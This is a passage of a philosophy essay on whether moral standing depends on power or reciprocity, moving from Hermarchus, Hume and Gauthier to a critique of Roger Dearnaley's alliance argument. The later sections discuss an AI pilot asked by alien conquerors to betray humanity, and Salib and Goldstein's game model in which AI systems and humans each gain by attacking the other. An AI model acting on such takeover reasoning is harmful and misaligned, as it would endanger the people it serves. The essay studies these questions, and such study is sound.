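Cruelty to a dog could still be wrong for reasons other than justice, but Epicurean ethics has few such reasons. Epicurus held that each person's own pleasure and freedom from pain are the only final goods, so a person has reason to spare others mainly for the sake of security or friendship. A being that is neither a partner in the pact nor a friend therefore has almost no moral weight.

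Hermarchus, who succeeded Epicurus as head of the school, worked out the case of animals in detail. His account survives because Porphyry, a vegetarian of the third century AD, reported it at length in *On abstinence from animal food*, where he set out his opponents' arguments before answering them. Porphyry seems to have copied Hermarchus's own words, since the text contains an "I" that must be Hermarchus's, as Boyd points out in *Porphyry, De Abstinentia I 7–12*.

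According to Hermarchus, the first lawgivers outlawed homicide because it harmed human life as a whole. People needed one another as defenders against wild animals and hostile strangers. He allowed that a natural kinship between beings of similar body and mind might also make us reluctant to kill each other, but he thought the main reason for the ban was its usefulness. Those who understood this needed no other reason to obey, and the lawgivers added punishments for everyone else.

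The same concern for safety led the lawgivers to permit the killing of animals, because people could survive only by fighting them off. Lions and wolves are no use to us in any number, so we destroy them altogether. Sheep and oxen are useful in moderate numbers, but if they multiplied without limit they would eat the food we need, so we kill the surplus. Hermarchus granted that if we could make a compact with animals that neither side would kill the other, then, in Thomas Taylor's 1823 translation, "it would be well to extend justice as far as to this", since the compact would make us safer. But he thought that animals without reason cannot share in law, and that only our freedom to kill them protects us from them.

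This is a nearly pure statement of the contingent view. Hermarchus excluded animals because they can't keep treaties, so a wolf that could keep one would come under justice. By Epicurus's rule, a human tribe that refused every treaty would fall outside justice. Epicurus also treated those who can't make treaties the same as those who won't, although we normally blame people only for refusing.

Hermarchus's argument gives a reason to kill dangerous animals and to keep flocks small, but no reason to be cruel. A shepherd gains no safety by skinning his surplus sheep alive. Hermarchus could say only that no rule of justice forbids it, so anyone who thinks the shepherd does wrong needs a reason that does not come from the pact.

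The Epicureans did notice the problem of the weak among human beings. The Roman poet Lucretius, who put Epicurus's philosophy into verse, imagined the first neighbors agreeing not to harm one another and entrusting their women and children to one another's protection. They conveyed with cries and gestures that it is right for everyone to pity the weak. The children in this story are protected without having bargained, but only because the men who bargained cared about them.

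### Hume's powerless creatures

A pact not to harm appeals most to people who can hurt each other. In Plato's *Republic*, written before Epicurus was born, Glaucon presents the popular opinion that justice is a compromise among people too weak to wrong others and get away with it. He says that a man strong enough to do so would be mad to accept it. Epicurus's surviving sayings do not cover what such a man would owe others. David Hume took up the question in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751).

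Hume imagined a species of rational creatures who live among us but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us, or make us feel their resentment however badly we provoked them. He thought that the laws of humanity would bind us to give them "gentle usage", but that justice would not restrain us, and the creatures could own nothing that we wanted. Our dealings with them would not be a society, which requires some degree of equality, and only our compassion would limit what we did.

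His reason was that rules of justice exist only because they are useful, and lapse when they stop being useful, as he thought they did in a famine. Rules of property are useful among people who would otherwise fight over things. Nobody has to fight creatures who cannot resist, so the stronger party gains nothing by granting them property.

Humanity and justice differ considerably in practice. Suppose Hume's creatures live around the only good harbor on a coast. We would be bound by humanity not to hunt them for sport, and probably to move them gently if we wanted the harbor. But we could take the harbor, and they would have no claim to compensation. Hume therefore held the weak form of the contingent view. His creatures have moral standing, since their suffering gives us a reason to treat them gently, and only their rights depend on their power.

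Hume thought this was plainly our situation with regard to animals. He wrote that Europeans were so superior to "barbarous Indians" that they were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position toward them, and threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He added that men in many nations had reduced women to a similar slavery, although he believed women could usually break up the men's alliance by their charm.

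The word "imagine" suggests that Hume thought the Europeans were mistaken. Their treatment of the Indians was inhumane on any view. But by his theory, they could have been mistaken about *justice* only if the Indians were less powerless than the Europeans supposed. If the Indians had been unable to resist, taking their land would not have been unjust, and it is hard to believe that better European guns could have made the conquest less unjust.

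### Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*

David Gauthier developed the idea of a mutually useful pact most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Philosophers call theories of this kind contractarian, to distinguish them from contractualist theories such as Scanlon's. Gauthier's bargainers look for terms that serve their own interests, whatever those are, and he did not assume that they care about each other.

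Suppose two farmers draw water from one stream. Each would do best by taking all he wants while the other holds back, but if both take all they want, the stream runs dry, so each is better off if both hold back. Gauthier argued that it is rational for each farmer to become someone who keeps an agreement to hold back as long as he expects the other to keep it. People can tell better than chance whether a neighbor is trustworthy, so those who keep agreements get opportunities that cheats do not.

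Gauthier also proposed a way to settle the terms. Each bargainer gives up some fraction of the most he could hope to gain, and the fair terms make the largest such fraction as small as possible. Gauthier excluded from the bargain anything people had gained by making others worse off. A slave owner, for example, cannot treat his slaves' obedience as an asset and demand payment for freeing them.

Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He remarked in a footnote that talk of helping disabled people live productive lives hides an issue nobody wants to face, because the services they need may cost more than anything they could produce.

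Gauthier's agreement excludes these beings because others would gain nothing by including them. Their inability to consent does not exclude them, since the agreement in modern contractarian theories is purely hypothetical, as Eggers explains in *Applied ethics*, and nobody has to express consent. We can ask what terms would benefit an infant and everyone else even though the infant cannot speak.

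The same reasoning can exclude able adults. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this the problem of group egoism, and Morris (1998), himself a contractarian, takes it up in *Justice, Reasons, and Moral Standing*. Each of us needs cooperation from some other people, but not from everyone. The members of a powerful group may get all the cooperation they need from one another. If they follow moral rules only for the sake of reciprocity, they have no reason to follow them when dealing with a weak group.

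### When attack pays better than a pact

A simple calculation shows how the weak group's protection depends on its power. Suppose a strong people and a weak people share a valley worth 100 units to whoever controls it. Under a pact they divide it equally, and each gets 50. If the strong people attack instead, they take the whole valley if they win and get nothing if they lose, and the fighting costs them 20 either way. Let *p* be their chance of winning. On average, an attack is then worth to them

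A = 100*p* − 20

| Chance that the strong win | Value of attack to the strong | Value of the equal pact to the strong | What the strong prefer | Most they would let the weak keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 50 | Pact | 70 |
| 60% | 40 | 50 | Pact | 60 |
| 70% | 50 | 50 | Indifferent | 50 |
| 80% | 60 | 50 | Attack | 40 |
| 90% | 70 | 50 | Attack | 30 |
| 99% | 79 | 50 | Attack | 21 |

The equal pact disappears once the stronger side's chance of victory passes 70 per cent. If moral standing is a product of this pact, the weak people lose it when that chance rises from 69 to 71 per cent, even if the only change is that their neighbors have bought better rifles.

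The weak people would probably offer better terms before an attack. Because war brings losses, the strong people should accept any pact that gives them more than an attack would, and the last column shows how much they could leave to the weak. Even with a 99 per cent chance of victory, they would do better to leave the weak people 20 units than to fight. But nearly all of that share comes from the losses they would avoid by not fighting. If the weak people also lose the ability to do any damage, those losses fall to zero, an attack at 99 per cent is worth 99 units, and the strong will leave them at most one unit. If victory is certain, the strong will leave them nothing. The weak people are then in the position of Hume's creatures, except that the calculation gives the strong no reason to treat them gently.

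Usefulness protects the weak as well as the ability to fight does. Suppose peace also brings the strong people a gain from trade, *g*, which a war would end. The equal pact is then worth 50 + *g* to them, and attack pays only if

*p* > (50 + *g* + 20) / 100

If trade is worth 15 units, the strong do better by attacking only when their chance of victory is above 85 per cent. If it is worth 30, they never do better by attacking. A people that cannot fight or trade is protected by neither the risk of defeat nor the value of trade.

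The calculation leaves out the attack's harm to its victims. Suppose the attack would leave the weak people 150 units worse off than the pact, because many of them would die. If the strong people gave this loss a weight of only 0.2, an attack with a 99 per cent chance of success would score 79 − 30 = 49, so they would keep the equal pact. Even a modest weight, such as a defender of the baseline view might propose, would therefore protect the weak when they no longer have the power to protect themselves.

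Gauthier would object that the attackers are profiting from coercion, which he ruled out. But his bargainers accept that restriction because they expect to gain from cooperating. At 99 per cent, the strong people gain more by conquest than by an equal division, so it is unclear why they should accept the restriction. They might do so out of caution, since the balance of power could change and other peoples may be watching. The argument about aliens depends partly on whether such caution is enough to protect a weak species from a strong one.

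### Those who can neither threaten nor contribute

In "Justice as Reciprocity Versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990), Allen Buchanan objected to making rights depend on what a person can offer others. On the theories he criticized, only people who contribute to the gains from cooperation, or at least can, have a right to share in them. On a subject-centered theory, people have basic rights because of something about themselves, such as their needs, whether or not it gives them any bargaining power. The baseline view is subject-centered in this sense. Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum raised similar objections, and together they suggest this argument against contractarians like Gauthier:

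1. If justice rests on mutual advantage, we owe justice to someone only if we gain from an agreement with her.
2. We gain from an agreement with her only if she could otherwise harm us or if she can benefit us.
3. Some human beings can do neither.
4. So, if justice rests on mutual advantage, we owe those human beings no justice.
5. But we do owe them justice, so justice does not rest on mutual advantage.

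An orphaned infant with a fatal illness fits the description in the third premise, as do some adults with profound disabilities. A contractarian can dispute the last step by saying, with Hume, that we owe these people kindness instead. Barry and Nussbaum thought this reply demoted them to objects of charity. A disabled woman who depends on charity has no grounds for complaint if her neighbors give their money to an opera house.

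Lister (2010) summarizes a further objection of Barry's in *Justice and Reciprocity*. A much more powerful side can dominate the other instead of cooperating with it. The weaker side will then accept very bad terms because domination would be worse, and those terms count as just under a theory that requires only mutual benefit. The lower rows of the table show this result.

Buchanan also pointed out that who can contribute depends partly on how a society chooses to organize its work. In a passage that Schmidtz (2012) quotes in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, he complained that if justice is reciprocity, we may be unable even to ask whether that choice was just. A man who uses a wheelchair can contribute nothing in an office reached only by stairs, but as much as anyone once the building has a lift. If only contributors have claims of justice, he has no claim to a lift while the building lacks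 one.

This objection is strongest for people who would be productive under a different arrangement. Nussbaum was also concerned with people, such as Eva Kittay's daughter, who would not become net contributors under any arrangement. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, call the general difficulty the "outlier problem". They keep the idea of a social contract but propose that people build it through trust instead of bargaining. This helps people who can take part in trusting relationships even if they produce nothing, but it does not obviously help people who cannot form such relationships.

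### Trustees for the weak

One reply is to let somebody bargain on behalf of those who cannot. Contractualists usually discuss this idea in connection with the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own talents, wealth or place in society. Since anyone might turn out to be poor, everyone has reason to protect the poor. Some of the people behind the veil could act as trustees for animals or for humans who cannot reason, much as a lawyer might represent a dog in a dispute over its owner's will.

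The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who thinks that animals lack moral standing, rejects this proposal in *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue* (1992). He argues that trustees would secure rights for animals equal to ours, since nobody behind the veil may assume that animals matter less, and he considers this too extreme. He also sees no reason to give trustees to animals but not to plants, mountains and ancient buildings. Neither objection seems decisive, because Singer would welcome equal consideration for animals, and a mountain has no welfare for a trustee to protect.

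Carruthers's main objection to appointing trustees for animals is that doing so has no independent justification. Contractualists try to explain morality as the rules that rational agents would agree on for how to treat one another. If they appoint trustees for animals, the rules become those that rational agents would agree on if they already believed that animals had moral standing, which makes the explanation circular. The same objection applies to Tom Regan's proposal that the people behind the veil should not know what species they will belong to. Carruthers replies that morality exists to make cooperative life possible among human beings, so their species is relevant and the veil should not hide it.

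The charge of circularity seems right, but it shows only that if animals have standing, they have it before anyone makes an agreement. A supporter of the baseline view can accept this and treat the trustee merely as a way of taking account of interests that already matter.

Trustees help even less in Gauthier's theory, because his bargainers know how strong they are. A skilled advocate for the weak people in the valley still could not change the numbers in the table, so she could only ask the strong people to care about something other than their own gains.

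### Social stability

Carruthers wanted to give moral standing to every human being, including those who cannot reason, without relying on trustees. He pointed out that rational people choosing moral rules would know general facts about human psychology, including that people love their infants, senile parents and disabled relatives no less for being unable to reason. If the rules left these relatives unprotected, many people could not bring themselves to obey, and some would fight. There is also no sharp line between humans who are rational agents and humans who are not, so trying to draw one would invite abuse. People who want a stable society therefore have reason to give all human beings the same basic rights.

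This differs from the loaned weight that a child's love gives to a goldfish, because the contractors' rule covers all human beings, including an orphan whom nobody loves. But the contractors adopt the rule because of how most people feel about most infants, not because of the infant's own good. If human feelings were different, the rule could be different too. The ancient Greeks and Romans abandoned unwanted newborns for centuries without falling into chaos, so if stability is the test, it is unclear what Carruthers could say against them.

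His argument also fits badly with what he says about animals. Many people care deeply about animals, but he argues that they could not reasonably reject rules that ignore animals' interests. Other people care just as deeply about standards of dress, sexual conduct or religion, and if every strong concern justified a veto, nobody could agree on anything. But a parent's love for an infant is also a strong concern. Carruthers can correctly reply that it is more widespread and harder to override, but that makes moral standing depend on how many people care and how much. In a society of devoted dog owners, the same argument would give standing to dogs.

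Carruthers considers whether the feelings of animal lovers could at least protect animals indirectly, as public affection can protect a beautiful old building. He admits this protection would cover only suffering that the public cannot avoid seeing. It would not explain why torturing a cat in private is wrong, and most people think such cruelty is wrong because of what it does to the cat.

Other contractarians are more hopeful about animals. *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (Cohen 2016) argues that critics, and sometimes Gauthier himself, make contractarianism look more exclusive than it is. Cohen thinks it can give many animals enough standing to require what we ordinarily call decent treatment, while allowing some beings more standing than others. His earlier work drew on bargainers' concern for others. An account that relies on such concern offers the least to parasites,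 because hardly anyone cares about them.

### Those who cannot reciprocate and those who will not

Gauthier's bargainers value reciprocity for what they get out of it. Allan Gibbard, whom Lister discusses, described people who instead treat others well on principle, if others treat them well. Barry replied that this still leaves out anyone with nothing to return. Lister answers Barry by asking whether reciprocity requires people to contribute, or only to be willing to contribute if they can.

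His answer depends on what he thinks fair sharing is for. Many egalitarians think that undeserved inequality is bad in itself, so that my sharing with you makes the world more just even if you would never share with me. Lister thinks we share fairly in order to have a relationship in which we recognize each other as equals. One person cannot create such a relationship alone, so a duty to share fairly depends on a reasonable assurance that others will do the same if they are able.

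Epicurus drew no distinction between peoples who could not make a pact and peoples who would not. On Lister's account, however, only refusal weakens a claim to a fair share. A man who could do his part but refuses fails to treat others as equals. A severely disabled woman who cannot work shows no such disrespect, so she keeps her claim to a fair share as a matter of justice rather than charity.

Lister also argues that many duties do not depend on reciprocity. We must not murder or torture even people who would do the same to us. Even if torture could be right when enough was at stake, he writes, we could not torture captured torturers for a small benefit. He also argues that if I can save you from drowning or starvation with little sacrifice, I must do so even if you would not do it for me.

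Lister explains the difference by what each duty requires. Whether I have shared fairly depends on how my portion compares with yours, and he thinks such comparisons matter mainly for what they express about our relationship. The duty not to kill involves no such comparison, and a life, or intense fear and suffering, is at stake whatever our relationship.

If Lister is right, the strong contingent view is false at least for human enemies, because a captured torturer still has a claim against us even though he would never have kept a pact. Lister offers examples and an explanation rather than a proof, and a consistent follower of Hermarchus could reject them. But the follower would then have to say that torturing a helpless prisoner for a trivial benefit does the prisoner no injustice if the prisoner's people have refused every treaty.

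Lister concedes that we owe no duties of justice to beings wholly incapable of a sense of justice, except perhaps those who once had the capacity or will develop it. Rawls avoided this conclusion on practical grounds, arguing that withholding justice from such people would put just institutions at too great a risk. Lister accepts it, but thinks contract theorists need not set a high threshold. He agrees with Nussbaum that people who cannot grasp abstract principles may still be capable of complex forms of reciprocity, and he thinks such people can qualify. Lister has not fully met Nussbaum's objection, however, because a human being with no capacity for mutual recognition would still fall outside justice.

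He still thinks we have a duty of humanity not to cause such beings pointless suffering. This duty would cover a parasitic worm if it can suffer. The worm cannot consider whether to live peacefully with us, so it isn't refusing to, and its failure to reciprocate shows no disrespect. Like Hume's creatures, it would have no rights of justice but some moral standing.

Lister keeps the main parts of this position in later work. The published article, *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* (2011), again includes disabled people in distributive justice because their inability to contribute involves no failure of recognition. His book *Justice and Reciprocity* (2024) treats reciprocity as a limiting condition on other duties and supports this with a view of equality as a relationship. According to New Books Network's summary of *Andrew Lister, "Justice and Reciprocity"*, he also limits this condition,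 so that some duties of justice remain unconditional.

Lister's view appears to have changed only on help. In 2010 he treated the duty of aid as unconditional. In *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income* (2020), he examines the objection that the state should not pay an income to people who could work but choose not to, and argues that it succeeds only if reciprocity can limit duties of assistance as well as duties to share fairly. That would make some aid conditional, but it would not make it permissible to kill or torture a healthy man who will not work, and refusing him an income is very different from letting him drown.

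## Moral weight that depends on a possible alliance

In the valley of the previous section, the weak people lost their protection as their neighbors grew stronger. Roger Dearnaley, the defender of alliances in the LessWrong thread, has an argument that would protect some weak peoples all the same, because they may not stay weak. He began it in *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, a series of posts about which beings a future society, and any powerful AI working for it, should look after. He treats this as a design problem. Since every ethical system recommends itself, he thinks we have to compare such systems by something outside ethics, and he asks which of them would let a society survive. He added the part about enemies in his comments under *Sympathy for the Model, or, Welfare Concerns as Takeover Risk*. Put together, the argument runs:

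1. A sapient species can keep adding to its technology, so sooner or later it will be able to build weapons of mass destruction.
2. If we deny such a species a place in our society and leave it alive, it will eventually use those weapons against us.
3. So in the long run we can only ally with it or fight a war of annihilation.
4. An alliance requires each side to give moral weight to the other side's members.
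5. A society should adopt moral rules that protect it from destruction.
6. So we should give moral weight to any sapient species with which we could safely ally.
7. If a safe alliance with a species is impossible, we should give its members no weight.

The final claim does not follow from the rest. The other steps show at most that a possible alliance is one reason to give a species weight. A doctor has a reason to treat a patient who pays her, but she may have another reason to treat one who can't. To conclude that a species we can't ally with has zero weight, Dearnaley also needs to claim that cooperation is the only reason to give a species weight, which the baseline view denies. He takes that claim from an evolutionary account of morality, which treats moral weight as a strategy social animals use to cooperate.

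### Sapience as culture, and the condition that drives evolved

Under Dearnaley's unusual definition, a species is sapient if it has the potential to pass on much more information to the next generation through culture than through genes. Chimpanzees and gorillas can learn some sign language, but they cannot transmit culture on that scale. Humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear power in about 300,000 years without reaching any obvious limit. He claims that Neanderthals made much the same tools for half a million years, so he thinks their biology must have limited what they could hand down.

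Many archaeologists would dispute this, since Neanderthal toolmaking did change, and early modern humans made similar tools for much of their history. An alien visitor 150,000 years ago would have had trouble telling which species would later build a bomb. This is a difficulty for a criterion meant to identify dangerous species in advance.

The definition suits the argument, because accumulated knowledge makes retaliation possible. It also applies to species, so a newborn child counts as a member of a sapient species. But it would leave out a solitary alien that had worked everything out for itself and taught nobody, however well it reasoned and however much it could suffer. Dearnaley does not extend the criterion to all sentient animals, because he thinks giving each ant the same weight as a human would doom us. He says in the thread that he eventually found a way to give rights to a whole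 ecosystem and a human population together, but that it is extremely complicated.

He adds a second condition, that an intelligent being should have moral worth only if it belongs to a sapient species whose drives evolved through natural selection, or is a very accurate emulation of such a being. He reasons that an evolved creature has to keep its body and surroundings in certain states. It suffers if we disturb those states and dies if we disturb them too much, so its needs matter to it, and nobody can simply redesign them. He also wants a rule that would stand up to scrutiny. If some family tried to persuade advanced AI systems that only the descendants of William Rockefeller Sr. have rights, a clever enough system would notice that the rule served the family's interests.

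### The simulated aliens

Dearnaley offers a test case in reply to the commenter who wanted an AI pilot to value the lives of any intelligent aliens it met. The pilot's ship finds a star surrounded by a swarm of machines whose matter is arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. The machines run about 10³³ sapient aliens, either uploaded or simulated, who think very fast. The aliens can tell that the ship comes from a rocky planet with oceans. They ask where the planet is, because such planets have minerals they need for the early stages of converting another star system.

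The aliens admit that perhaps 10¹⁰ people live there and that they will have to make those people extinct, since they will not share their living space even with simulations of them. They argue that the pilot ought to help plan the invasion, because if it gives each alien even a tiny fraction of a human being's moral weight, the aliens together far outweigh humanity. They promise to remember its help with gratitude after they have dismantled it too. Dearnaley stipulates that the pilot is certain they mean it. The aliens may even show it proof that they exterminated the previous inhabitants of the system they now occupy. He wants the pilot to tell the aliens that they have forfeited the weight it gave them out of respect for human wishes, and then to destroy itself at once. He thinks it would be even better for the pilot to do so without answering.

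The sum is easy to check. Let each human have a weight of 1 and each alien a weight of *w*, and suppose that each alien stands to gain as much as each human stands to lose. The aliens then come out ahead if

10³³ × *w* > 10¹⁰, that is, if *w* > 10⁻²³

| Weight of each alien | Total for the aliens | Total for the humans | Which side the sum favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³³ | 10¹⁰ | Aliens |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10²³ | 10¹⁰ | Aliens |
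| 10⁻²² | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ | Aliens, by 10 to 1 |
| 10⁻²³ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | Neither |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | Humans, by 10 to 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 10¹⁰ | Humans |

A weight of 10⁻²⁴ would also save the Earth from this swarm, but a hundred such swarms would lower the limit to 10⁻²⁵. If we measure welfare by experienced time, and the aliens live a million times faster than we do, the limit for a single swarm falls to 10⁻²⁹. Only a weight of zero protects humanity against any number of aliens.

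However, the aliens who would live in our solar system do not exist yet, and the 10³³ who are asking already have a home. The baseline view leaves open whether we have any reason to bring more beings like them into existence. If we have none, only what the present aliens would gain from a new colony counts in their favor. Each of them might gain very little, but even if the colony were worth only a trillionth of a human life to each alien, and aliens had the same weight as humans, their gains would total 10²¹ lives. Someone who holds the strong form of the baseline view can answer more directly that the people of Earth have a right not to die for someone else's expansion, whatever the total.

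Dearnaley's own figures suggest that the aliens refuse to share a world with us, although he presents them as beings who cannot. He estimates that the matter in one human body could run a hundred million simulated aliens. If a simulated human needed no more matter than a simulated alien, the aliens could house all of humanity in the matter of a hundred human bodies. People might not accept life in a simulation, but the aliens don't offer it, and they could also look for an uninhabited planet. Their policy makes coexistence impossible, and they could change it.

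He also considers reasonable aliens. An alliance with them would require us to give them moral weight, and he admits that balancing two groups of such unequal size would take "rather large fudge factors" in the weight of each individual. If the two species counted equally as groups, each alien would get 10⁻²³ of a person's weight, and a billion aliens together would get a hundred-trillionth. By weight alone, we could kill all billion to spare one person a stubbed toe, so the terms of the alliance would have to forbid it. In Dearnaley's scheme, then, an ally's weight would mainly reflect how the two sides had divided things up, and very little of how much it matters when an ally gets hurt.

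### Whether the only choices are alliance and annihilation

Dearnaley says there are "(presumably)" only two eventual outcomes, and is right to hedge. A young species might take hundreds of thousands of years to build dangerous weapons, if it ever did. A sapient species that lived underwater and could not make fire might never learn to work metal. Meanwhile, we could watch such species, and we would be advancing too.

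The threat of future retaliation is also a poor reason for kindness to a species that is still weak. Dearnaley notes in passing that denying a species citizenship is dangerous only if we don't also drive it extinct. Killing it early would remove the danger, possibly with little loss to the stronger side. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) call this incentive the Thucydides Trap. A party that is stronger today but expects to be weaker later has a strong reason to crush its rival now, and they mention that the Peloponnesian War and World War I may have begun this way. Dearnaley says that a sapient species without technology still deserves moral worth. But if survival is the only standard, his first two premises support killing the species early about as well as they support an early treaty with it.

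Separation is one way to live with another species without allying with it. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean drive off visitors, and India forbids anyone to go there. They have made no agreement with the outside world and could do it no serious harm, yet both sides have survived. Separation from a powerful species would be harder. Distance would slow an invasion, since even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, but a sufficiently advanced civilization might be able to wreck a planet from afar.

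Deterrence is another possibility. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies with nuclear weapons for about forty years, and neither annihilated the other. Dearnaley could reply that deterrence only has to fail once. If it has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting a century is about 37 per cent. This is a serious worry, but alliances break down too, and one with the same yearly risk would be no more likely to last.

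Dearnaley accepts containment for large carnivores. He writes that when a tiger wanders into a village, people put it in a zoo or a nature reserve, and only then give it any moral weight. He would probably say, perhaps rightly, that a sapient prisoner is different because it will resent its confinement and learn how to escape. But no one can ally with a tiger, caged or not, and it still regains moral weight once it cannot hurt anyone. In this case, moral weight seems to depend on safety and not on a possible alliance, unless the caged tiger has only the loaned weight that its admirers give it.

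Not every alliance requires moral weight. Britain and the Soviet Union were allies from 1941 because both needed to defeat Germany, although neither government had much regard for the other. Each had to keep enough of its promises to make the arrangement worthwhile. Dearnaley claims only that giving weight to the members of both groups is "generally" necessary. He may be right about permanent alliances, since a partner who cares nothing for us will leave when it benefits from leaving.

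### Dissenters, children and the disarmed

The argument treats a species as a single party that can make or break an alliance. The alien swarm's commander, if it has one, may be such a party, but the swarm's 10³³ inhabitants are not. If one in a million of them opposes the conquest, there are 10²⁷ dissenters, or about 10¹⁷ for every living human. Dearnaley's reply to the swarm removes their moral weight along with everyone else's in the swarm. It also removes the moral weight of alien children, if the aliens have any, even though the children had no part in the decision.

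In a war, we might not be able to spare the dissenters. If the only way to save the Earth were to destroy the whole swarm, many people would think it permissible but terrible for the dissenters. On Dearnaley's view, only the first judgment makes sense. If a dissenter's weight is zero, her death is no moral loss, and we need not look for a plan that would spare her, even if that plan would take almost no extra effort and even if she had slipped the pilot a warning.

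Dearnaley lets human enemies regain moral weight once we capture them or they surrender. Presumably an alien that surrendered would regain some weight too. But his rule for species implies that it would not, since the swarm as a whole will still never ally with us. If a prisoner counts because she is now harmless, then an alien child on the swarm who was never able to harm us should count as well. And if we may count individuals separately whenever we can tell them apart, the alliance between species is no longer what gives any of them weight.

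A defender of the argument could say that we usually can't tell individuals apart at interstellar distances, and that a rule has to be simple enough to follow in an emergency. This is a fair point about how to act when we know little, and it gives us a reason to fire on a ship without knowing who is aboard. But it does not show that an innocent passenger had no moral weight.

### Who decides that an alliance is impossible

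In the story, the pilot knows that the aliens are sincere and will not change their minds. People seldom know this about real enemies, and the side that judges them often wants their land. Hume describes Europeans who imagined that they owed no justice to the peoples they were conquering.

People have also been wrong about who could never be an ally. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and many people in each country came to see the other as a permanent enemy. A Frenchman who concluded in 1944 that no lasting alliance with Germany was possible would have had excellent evidence, but he would have been wrong. In 1951 both countries signed the treaty that founded the European Coal and Steel Community.

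One cautious response would be to weigh the aliens by the chance that an alliance is possible, much as Sebo weighs a creature by the chance that it is sentient. If allies had the same weight as humans, any chance above 10⁻²³ would make the aliens outweigh humans, and no evidence about a civilization we had just met could make us certain enough that an alliance was impossible. Dearnaley could reply that allies would only ever get their tiny negotiated share, so humans would still outweigh them. Or he could refuse to do the sum, because he sees weight as something we assign as a strategy, with no hidden fact about it for us to get wrong.

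Mistakes still matter if moral weight is a strategy, since a needless war could destroy us. The rule may even make such a war more likely. If each species knows that the other will give it no weight after deciding that peace is hopeless, each has a reason to strike as soon as it suspects the other is close to deciding this. A species known to keep some concern for its enemies, and to look for ways to spare them, might be safer to approach. It could be exploited if it let that concern override its defenses, but it can recognize a small pro tanto reason against killing an enemy without weakening them.

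### Powerful beings that did not evolve

A species can meet Dearnaley's condition of sapience without meeting his condition of evolved drives. Suppose that long ago some aliens designed a species of living creatures to farm their planet, chose its drives, and died out. The creatures are now numerous, sociable and armed with nuclear weapons, and they want to be left in peace. They can retaliate as well as any evolved species, and we could make a treaty with them. Every part of the alliance argument supports giving them moral weight, but the second condition excludes them because natural selection didn't produce their drives.

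His reasons for the requirement do not help with this case. He says that an evolved creature's wants are hard to redesign, but nobody is left to redesign the farmers, and we could not do it without their consent or a war. He also says that disturbing an evolved creature makes it suffer or die, but the same is true of the farmers. *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, a later post in the series, argues that a constructed being takes its purpose from whoever made it, and should have no self-interest if its makers were competent. That tells us how to make such beings, but once careless makers have produced one with self-interest, we face the same question about how to treat it as we do with anything else that can fight back.

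In the later thread, Dearnaley seems to have loosened the requirement. He gives four conditions for granting moral weight: a being acts socially in a way that resembles the behavior humans evolved, it wants moral weight, we want to cooperate with it, and trying to do so would not be a fatal mistake. The farmers could meet all four. These conditions fit the alliance argument much better, but they give up the claim that evolved beings have a special place. They also require a being to want moral weight, which infants don't, so protecting infants needs a different justification.

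Dearnaley is thinking mainly of AI systems when he discusses constructed beings. He holds that a fully aligned system, meaning one that wants exactly what humanity collectively wants and nothing for itself, should have no standing and would politely refuse it. Present systems are not fully aligned, and he thinks they meet his four conditions, though more powerful ones may not. Salib and Goldstein also consider capable systems whose goals conflict with ours, but they recommend legal rights. In their model, humans and AI systems each get 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. They argue that a right not to be switched off would probably not prevent this, because it burdens humans without benefiting them, so the systems would expect humans to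 revoke it. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue would work better, because they allow trade, and the gains from many years of trade can exceed the gains from victory. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not prevent conflict with an all-powerful system, which would have no need to trade. They also say that their model does not depend on the systems' mental states or moral worth.

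### Moral weight or prudent treatment

If bargaining can justify rights for beings whose moral worth we have left open, then a good argument for cooperating with a species need not establish that it matters morally. Dearnaley acknowledges that his case for including sapient species is "a 'might makes right' argument" and defends it by arguing that an ethical system should not lead to nuclear war.

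This kind of argument has the same limit as the pact in the valley. If we became permanently safe from our alien allies and no longer needed their trade, the only objection under it to hunting them for sport would be that it might turn out badly for the hunters.

Dearnaley might answer that prudence gives us a reason to become people who really care about their allies, because partners who merely calculate are hard to trust. Gauthier argued similarly that it is in our interest to be someone who keeps agreements. This is the most attractive version of the view, and it is consistent with standing in the full sense, since a relationship can lead us to care about someone for her own sake. But concern of that kind doesn't normally disappear when the relationship ends. A man whose friend betrays him may lock his door and call the police, and still hope that she doesn't get hurt. If our concern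 for our alien allies would vanish once the alliance became impossible, it is doubtful that we ever cared about them for their own sake.

The argument also gives no grounds for objecting to the conquerors. Humanity is neither useful as an ally nor dangerous as an enemy to 10³³ aliens who can take the Earth whenever they find it, so by the reasoning Dearnaley recommends to us, they should give us no weight. He calls them genocidal and unreasonable, and most readers will agree, but on his account it is hard to see what mistake they are making, since they are right that they do not need us. On the baseline view, they ignored the reason to stop that the lives of 10¹⁰ people gave them.

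Dearnaley would not accept that he owes an answer to this. In *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* he sets aside whether moral claims have authority over everyone, and uses "ought" as an engineer does in saying that we ought to choose a stronger beam so that the bridge will not collapse. On LessWrong, where the post appears as *7. Evolution and Ethics*, a reader asked whether evolved beings have special status only within the ethical framework of some evolved beings, and he confirmed that they do. His claims are then advice to a species that wants to survive. Much of it is good advice, and a defender of the baseline view can follow nearly all of it. She too would keep the Earth's location secret and prefer a treaty to a war. She disagrees only when he tells her to give the aliens no moral weight. His best reason for that is that any weight she gives them, multiplied by 10³³, may require more than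 humanity can give.

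## Whether small moral weights add up

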